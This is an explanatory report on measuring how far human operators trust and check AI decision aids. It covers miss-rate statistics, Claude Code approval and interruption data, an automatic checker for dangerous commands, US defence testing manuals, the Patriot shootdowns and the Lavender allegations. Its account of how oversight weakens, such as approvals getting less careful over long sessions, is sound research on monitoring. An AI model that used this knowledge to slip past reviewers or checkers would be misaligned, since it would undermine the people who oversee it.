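If she catches all 12, her record is perfect, but she may still be likely to miss some in future. If she misses a proportion *m* of errors in the long run, her chance of catching 12 in a row is:

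(1 − *m*)¹²

This chance is still 5% when *m* is 22%, so by the usual 95% standard her perfect record is compatible with missing up to 22% of errors. The number of errors also varies by chance. If only six occurred and she caught them all, the upper limit would be 39%.

To bring the limit down to 5%, she would have to catch 59 errors in a row, which would take about two and a half years. By then, the software, the mix of cases and perhaps her job would have changed.

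Detecting a decline is even harder. Suppose an operator catches all six errors in the first three months and four of six in the next three. If her chance of missing an error had stayed the same, both misses would fall in the second period 23% of the time. Her record is therefore weak evidence that she has become less careful.

Pooling data across operators helps only with questions about the group. Ten operators would see about 120 errors. If the operators caught every one, the upper limit for their average miss rate would be 2.5%, but the limit for each individual would still be 22%. The group figure is less certain if all 10 saw the same 12 errors, because those errors may have been easy to catch.

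Evaluators can collect evidence faster by planting errors in a simulator or in replays of recorded data. Planting ten a month for six months would give 60 errors, and if an operator caught them all, the upper limit on their miss rate would fall to 5%. But if 10 of every 200 recommendations are deliberately wrong, the aid's error rate rises from 1% to about 6%. Operators may notice and check more, as students did after training with an aid that missed faults, and the test would then measure how they use a worse aid than the one in the field.

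In a large civilian test, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command while each of 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The 97% approval rate in ordinary use could not have shown this decline, because most ordinary commands are safe.

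The drop occurred within sessions, so it does not show what happens over months. It was also measured across different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. None of their own work was at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace most manual approvals with automatic checks.

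### Civilian records of use over time

Businesses face a similar problem when they judge from usage records whether staff have adopted an AI tool. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, criticises dashboards of active users because they count an employee who tries an assistant twice a week the same as one whose job it has transformed. Young cites the analytics company ActivTrak's records on more than 120,000 workers, in which 82% of AI users were still using AI a quarter later, but only about 2% had made it a consistent part of their work.

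Young proposes five stages of adoption (Notice, Attempt, Navigate, Transform and Embed) and defines each by thresholds in the usage data. So far, the method has distinguished healthy adoption from five kinds of failure only in artificial data. Young acknowledges that this shows the stages can be computed, but not that the thresholds match what happens in real organisations. Adoption also differs from reliance, since operators ordered to open an aid on every watch could use it steadily but ignore its advice.

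The method scores only groups, because Young expects personal scores to feel like surveillance and discourage honest use. Military logs could have the same problem. If operators know that their commander counts how often they open the source imagery, some may open it without looking, which would raise the verification ratio without any additional checking. Group scores reduce that temptation but make crew rotation harder to detect. Evaluators would have to keep separate totals for each starting month and record who left.

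### Automatic approval and other forms of oversight

Claude Code's records show how people change the way they supervise an agent. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose too. New users stopped the agent in about 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for experienced users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one instruction and the next.)

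Experienced users seem to rely on the agent more when judged by approvals alone, but less when judged by interruptions alone. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action before it happens and so have little reason to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something goes wrong.

Some oversight also happens before the agent starts. Daniel Vaughan (2026) summarises a study of software developers that found four forms of oversight, two of which come before the agent writes any code. Evaluators would need different log entries for each:

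| Form of oversight | What to log |
|---|---|
| Setting limits in advance | Permissions, blocked actions and every change to them |
| Planning with the agent | Plans that the user edits, rejects or approves |
| Watching it work | Interruptions, the reasons for them, and which windows are open |
| Reviewing the result | Files the user opens, tests they run and changes they reverse |

Users seem to examine plans more closely than single actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Suppose an intelligence analyst approves 97 of an agent's 100 steps in her first week and rejects three. Six months later, she sends its plan back once, lets 100 steps run automatically and interrupts twice. The share of steps that ran without her objection has gone up, but she intervened three times in each case. Her later interventions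 may matter more, because correcting a plan can prevent dozens of bad steps.

However, more interruptions do not prove that experienced users watch more closely. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. About 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Longer turns also offer more opportunities to interrupt. If new users' turns averaged five actions and experienced users' averaged 12, the per-turn rates of 5% and 9% would equal 1.0 and 0.75 interruptions per 100 actions, so experienced users would interrupt less often per action. The figures of five and 12 come from Anthropic's later comparison of novices and experts at a task, not of new and experienced Claude Code users, so the calculation shows only that counting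 per action instead of per turn can reverse the comparison.

The comparison is also between different people. It covers users who joined after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been keener on automatic approval from the start, and people who disliked the agent had probably stopped using it. Part of the increase may also come from users learning how to change the default setting, which required manual approval. To measure how individuals change, an evaluator would need to follow the same users from their first session.

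An agent's results can improve as its users give it more freedom. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help. An evaluator could treat the fall in interventions as complacency only if staff were missing the remaining errors more often.

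Auto mode further complicates the record because a second program checks the agent's commands. In Anthropic's test, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. Switching it on may be sensible, but the user then relies on both the agent and the checker. If a military aid worked this way, evaluators would need to log what the checker blocked and allowed, and separately measure how often operators looked at either.

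## How do armed forces measure trust and reliance in AI tests?

US rules require operational testers to evaluate how people work with an AI system, but let them choose the measures. The Pentagon's non-binding guidance recommends both surveys and observation of behaviour. But *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) points out that testing in practice has focused on the technical system's performance and reliability, not on how it works with its operators.

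### The binding US manual

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which check whether a system works under realistic conditions. Among other things, testers must evaluate:

- "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system"
- how well the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it goes beyond its expected performance
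- the user's ability to "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors"

Confidence is an attitude, so a questionnaire could measure it. Testers would have to observe how operators react to unexpected behaviour, for example by planting errors in a simulator. But the manual's procedures don't specify a trust scale or require testers to log operators' actions. One programme could therefore use the 12-item Jian checklist while another counts the planted errors operators catch, and nobody could compare the results.

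The wording about confidence is also easy to satisfy. Operators can be confident in a poor system, and this part of the manual does not require a check on whether their confidence matches its performance. The requirement to test reactions to unexpected behaviour partly compensates, because overconfident operators are likely to do badly on that test.

The manual's terms "response time" and "workload" could also mislead a test team. The manual requires measures of both, but defines them as how quickly the system responds and how much work it can handle. A programme could report both without recording how long operators took to decide or how busy they were.

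The manual calls for "quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of human operators", which could include eye tracking. Every programme's test strategy must also include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming.

Programmes must list the metrics they will re-evaluate during operations and have a plan to monitor for changes in the design or environment that may require new tests. A programme could follow this plan and still not notice a crew gradually ceasing to check the AI's output, because neither the design nor the environment would have changed.

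The manual does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), so it has no operational test procedure for a chatbot that an armed force gives its staff officers.

### What the Pentagon's guidance adds

In April 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published a framework for testing AI together with its users. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) summarises the framework. The guidebook is for developmental tests, which take place while engineers are still working on a system.

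The framework covers 13 topics, including workload, training and operators' knowledge of the system's limits. For trust and reliance, it advises test teams to "measure warfighter trust across operational conditions and evaluate calibration relative to system performance". The methods it suggests across the 13 topics include surveys, interviews and behavioural tests, but CDAO acknowledges that several topics need new survey scales.

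Some of the other advice affects measures of reliance. Testers should measure workload under abnormal as well as normal conditions, and should assess training with representative troops instead of engineers, contractors or "golden" (hand-picked) crews. A hand-picked crew may be unusually good at the task without the aid, and so rely on it less than an ordinary crew would.

The framework is less helpful on calibration. It treats trust as a belief and reliance as use of the system, but then counts trust as properly calibrated when the operator's "reliance on the system matches the system's performance". By that standard, operator B in the earlier example, who accepted every wrong label from a 90% accurate aid, has well-calibrated trust even if she distrusts the aid. Test teams can avoid this problem by reporting the calibration of trust and the calibration of reliance separately.

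*Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025) notes that people often confuse trust with trustworthiness, and that the US defense department now uses definitions from the standards institute NIST. These define trust as an attitude, much as Lee and See did.

The Department of Defense AI guidebook's advice on human-machine teams lists measures of trust, trust calibration, automation bias (following automated advice too readily) and algorithm aversion (rejecting advice because it comes from an algorithm). It also calls for observing the team's decisions and actions, and for instruments that show where the team is focusing its attention. Testers need to know whether the team made its decisions for valid reasons, as well as whether the results were good. If an operator accepts a correct label without looking at the image, her decision is right, but testers can learn little from it about what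 she will do when the label is wrong.

The guidebook repeats the framework's warning that troops often lose engagement with their work as AI takes over tasks. It therefore advises that test strategies should consider evaluating the troops as well as the system after fielding. Nothing in the binding manual comes as close to calling for reliance to be measured over months.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers systems that act physically, such as uncrewed vehicles, and excludes decision aids that do not, so an aid that only labels images is outside its scope. The guidebook suggests measuring accuracy, response time and how closely the team carries out the commander's intent. If a human supervises the system and can step in, it says testers should check whether the system raises an alert when something goes wrong and whether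 the human responds well. This check measures alert compliance, but not what the human does when the system fails without raising an alert.

The guidebook also recommends "cognitive instrumentation", which records the machine's perception, reasoning and planning, not the operator's. A test team would have to combine this record with an operator log to find out, for example, whether a pilot took over before or after the machine made a mistake.

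Takeovers are hard to interpret when it is unclear who should be in control. In one case in the guidebook, experts carried out a hazard analysis before the flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The mandatory safety reviews were already complete, but the experts found 50 more safety-critical issues, and the test team made 49 changes to its procedures. One problem was that the procedures for handing control between human and machine were sometimes ambiguous. A pilot who took over under such procedures may have misunderstood them rather than distrusted the aircraft.

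| Document | Trust surveys | Operators' behaviour | After fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense manual (binding) | Requires evaluation of confidence, but names no survey | Requires evaluation of reactions, but no operator log | Requires monitoring of the system |
| CDAO framework | Recommended | Behavioural tests recommended | Suggests evaluating system and troops |
| Department of Defense AI guidebook | Lists trust measures and repeats the framework's advice | Recommends observing decisions and recording attention | Repeats the framework's advice |
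| Department of Defense autonomy guidebook | Mentions trust measures, but prescribes no survey | Recommends measures such as response time | Supports assessment throughout the system's life |

The autonomy guidebook describes the department's measures of human-autonomy teaming as not yet "comprehensive or mature". It also warns that validating measures of trust will need significant investment.

### Which US documents apply in late 2026?

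The department now calls itself the Department of War, but its documents on AI testing have kept their old names. Its official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, includes entries as recent as July 2026 and shows no changes to Manual 5000.101. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, runs to April 2026 and lists no replacement for the AI guidebook. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation* page still has sections for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

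As of March 2026, the department planned to revise its weapons testing policies by the end of the year, according to GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress.

*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, October 2026) describes a GAO report which found that Pentagon AI projects do not always follow the department's own guidelines closely. The projects GAO surveyed included target recognition.

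Staff losses have also made oversight harder. In a June 2026 review, GAO found that the Pentagon's operational test office lost many of its staff in 2025, and that those who remained had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Evaluating human reliance takes specialist skills, so the losses may affect it more than simpler checks of whether a system works.

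### Britain, Australia and NATO

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its ethical principles for AI in 2022 and followed them in November 2024 with a directive, Joint Service Publication 936. One of the principles is that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. A questionnaire such as TOAST could measure whether operators think they understand a system. Testers could check whether operators actually understand it by asking them to predict its output in new cases.

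Australian defence scientists made trust one of five main topics in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, published in 2021, along with responsibility, governance, law and traceability. The method includes a checklist, a risk matrix and a more detailed plan for high-risk projects. These help programmes identify and record ethical risks, but they do not measure how much an operator relies on a system.

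NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI require testing of safety, security and robustness throughout a system's life. Trust is not one of the six principles, so a member state could follow them closely and still have no figures on whether its operators check the system's output.

### What military programmes have measured

The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI called for a test framework to support "warfighter trust" by combining real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and feedback from users. User feedback would show what operators think of a system, and real-time monitoring could show how they use it, but only if programmes record the operators as well as the algorithm.

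In 2023, the Pentagon's research office and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation to develop ways of measuring trust. The centre has worked with more than 80 soldiers, many more than the 17 Army aviators and 28 participants in the F-16 simulator experiment described earlier.

Even a study of 80 people would usually miss a correlation between trust and reliance as weak as 0.15, the average in Patton's review. A group that size is better for checking whether soldiers' trust falls when a system gets worse, because each soldier can use both a good and a bad version.

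DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, tried to infer trust from behaviour in its Air Combat Evolution programme. Researchers fitted sensors to an L-29 training jet to record the pilot's physical responses, including where the pilot looked. The pilot sat in the rear seat and managed a wider battle on a display. A safety pilot in the front seat carried out an AI's commands by hand, so the AI appeared to be flying the aircraft. The researchers compared how often the rear pilot looked outside to check the manoeuvres with how much time that pilot spent on the battle display.

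This design has an advantage over simply counting glances because looking outside to check on the AI leaves the pilot less time for the second task, the battle. But a pilot may also look outside to search for other aircraft or to avoid feeling sick. DARPA could separate these reasons by comparing the same pilot's glances on flights with the AI and on flights the pilot believes a human is controlling.

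In 2023, a DARPA programme flew an AI-controlled F-16 in close-range dogfights against one flown by a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the AI-controlled jet could switch off the AI, but DARPA reported that they did not need to during the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence about the AI's flying but weak evidence that the pilots trusted it, because a pilot who was nervous but never intervened would have left the same record. The programme also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so a pilot's opinion of the AI on one flight may not have applied to the version on the next.

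The Air Force study of a collision avoidance system used interviews and surveys in operational units, but had little behavioural data to compare with the answers.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show why evaluators need to know how a crew reached its decision. A British board of inquiry examined one of them, the loss of a Tornado aircraft and its two crew. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. An electronic query to identify the aircraft as friendly received no reply, and the Patriot crew fired in self-defence.

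The crew had about one minute to decide. Their unit's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they had limited contact with other units that might have recognised the aircraft. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It also found that the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered many such missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have.

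A sceptical crew could have asked whether Iraq had a missile that flew like this, but a log of recommendations and decisions would not show whether anyone did.

If crews had been required to approve the nine missile intercepts and the two attacks on friendly aircraft, and had approved them all, their acceptance rate would have been 100%, and 82% of the recommendations they accepted would have been right. Until the first mistake, that share would also have been 100%. Crews could have produced this record whether they carefully questioned every track or questioned none.

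In the F/A-18C case, the operators may not have accepted any recommendation that an evaluator could count. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a headquarters ordered its Patriot batteries to ready their launchers after what looked like a missile appeared. One battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as its launchers were ready, although nobody had ordered it to attack. An evaluator would have found the relevant decision, the choice of automatic mode, in the record of system settings, perhaps hours before the launch.

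A test team could check whether crews question the system by including friendly aircraft that resemble missiles in an exercise. The team would log whether the crew contacts another unit, examines the track's speed and height, or holds fire. The exercise should also include missile tracks, because a crew that spends too long questioning every track could be hit.

### Approval times in Gaza

In April 2024, the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site *Local Call* published allegations by six Israeli intelligence officers that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza as potential bombing targets. The officers alleged that staff often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving it, mainly to confirm that the person was male. According to them, this happened even though the army's own check of a sample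 had already found that about 10% of the people marked were not the intended kind of target.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether a person is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's directives.

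These accounts conflict on what the staff checked, which matters more than how many seconds they spent. If the officers are right, the check could not detect the most important mistake, marking a man who is not a militant. Suppose Lavender marks 100 men and 10 of them are not militants. Staff who confirm only that each person is male will approve all 100, and a log would show a completed check for each one.

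If the military's account is right, a record of the whole process should show analysts opening other intelligence about each person. They might have done so hours earlier, and the 20 seconds might cover only someone else's final approval. An evaluator would therefore need the written procedure and a log of every step, including the sources each user opened.

The officers also described pressure from their superiors to produce more targets, so staff could have approved recommendations in 20 seconds even if they doubted them.

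### Secrecy and missing ground truth

Armed forces have good reasons to keep interaction logs secret. The Department of Defense AI guidebook warns that even a public request for bids can show an adversary gaps in the military's AI capabilities. A detailed override log could reveal much more. If operators regularly correct an aid's labels for one type of decoy, an enemy who saw the log would know that this decoy fools the aid.

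Secrecy weakens the research because outside experts cannot check an analysis, and one service may repeat another's mistakes. Even inside a force, the person who analyses the log may lack clearance to see the intelligence that shows which labels were right. Evaluators could still publish their methods, the number of operators and the correlation between trust and reliance, while withholding the types of vehicle and the aid's accuracy on each.

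The binding manual requires testers to evaluate the AI model on an independent dataset that developers have not seen, with realistic scenarios and unfamiliar examples. This dataset could also provide ground truth for measuring reliance. A test team could show some of the same cases to operators and measure whether they follow the model's wrong outputs.

When experts review past cases from the field, they should judge each image without seeing the aid's label or the operator's decision. Otherwise, they may rely on the aid and confirm its mistakes. They should also be able to mark a case as unresolved, because forcing them to guess would make the ground truth look more certain than it is. Evaluators can then calculate each result twice, once assuming the aid's label was right in every unresolved case and once assuming it was wrong in every one.

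### When operators know they are logged

People often behave more carefully under observation. In a hospital study using electronic records, Srigley and colleagues (2014) found that people used hand-hygiene dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. The electronic counting ran all the time, so the visible auditor seems to have mattered more than the knowledge that a machine was counting.

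Operators may try to show that they are paying attention when an evaluator stands behind them or a commander reads out their checking rates at the weekly meeting. They may take longer over each label, open more images and override the aid more often.

If this effect fades, a crew can seem to be growing complacent. Suppose operators normally open the source image for 60% of labels. In the first month of a trial they open it for 80%, because they know evaluators are watching. By the fourth month they have stopped thinking about the log and are back to 60%. The evaluator sees a fall of 20 percentage points, although the operators have only returned to their usual habits.

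A test team can estimate how being watched affects operators' checking by starting visible observation in different months for different crews, after all the crews have had the same amount of practice with the aid. If checking rises in each crew when observation begins, being watched is probably the cause. The team could also tell operators that it will not use the log for discipline or promotion. Operators are more likely to believe this if commanders cannot open individual records.

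### A monthly record for an image-analysis cell

This invented example combines a log, a trust probe and expert review. An aid labels vehicles in aerial images, and analysts in one cell accept or override each label. Different analysts work the cell's busy night watch and its quieter day watch.

Every label has a case number, under which the log stores the software version, the length of the queue, each source the analyst opened, the decision and the time of every event. At the end of a watch, analysts answer the question "How much do you trust the aid's labels?" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). An independent party uses code numbers to link the answers to the log.

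Reviewers then judge all the overridden labels and 100 randomly chosen accepted labels from each watch. If they reviewed only overrides, they would miss the wrong labels that analysts had accepted.

| Measure | Night watch | Day watch |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Labels shown | 1,000 | 500 |
| Median queue | 35 labels | 3 labels |
| Labels accepted | 960 (96%) | 400 (80%) |
| Source image opened before deciding | 15% | 90% |
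| Median response time | 4 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Average trust | 2.8 | 5.9 |
| Trust probes answered | 41 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
| Overridden labels that were wrong | 24 of 40 | 72 of 100 |
| Accepted labels that were wrong | 10 of 100 reviewed, with 5 unresolved | 2 of 100 reviewed |

To estimate how many of the aid's mistakes each watch caught, the evaluator scales up the sample of accepted labels:

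- Night: 10% of 960 accepted labels is 96 missed mistakes. The watch caught 24, so its share is 24 / (24 + 96) = 20%.
- Day: 2% of 400 accepted labels is 8 missed mistakes. The watch caught 72, so its share is 72 / (72 + 8) = 90%.

If all five unresolved labels were wrong, the night watch's share would fall to 14%. With sampling error also included, the plausible range is about 10% to 31% for the night watch and 72% to 97% for the day watch, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

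The night watch reports low trust but accepts nearly every label, so training these analysts to be more sceptical would probably not help. Even if every missing answer had been a 7, their trust would average only 4.1. The long queue and four-second decisions suggest that they lack the time to check. The evaluator can test this with a simulator replay like the one described earlier, changing only the queue length. If analysts with a short queue open more images and catch more mistakes, the cell needs more analysts at night or fewer labels to review.

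The day watch reports high trust but overrides one label in five. Its analysts open most of the images and catch most of the mistakes. An evaluator who saw only the acceptance rate might conclude that they dislike the aid, and one who saw only the trust score might conclude that they follow it blindly. They may value the aid because it finds vehicles quickly, and have learned which labels to doubt. The evaluator can ask them and look at the 28 correct labels that they overrode. If most of these show the same kind of vehicle, a short lesson on that vehicle would help more than a general instruction to trust the aid.
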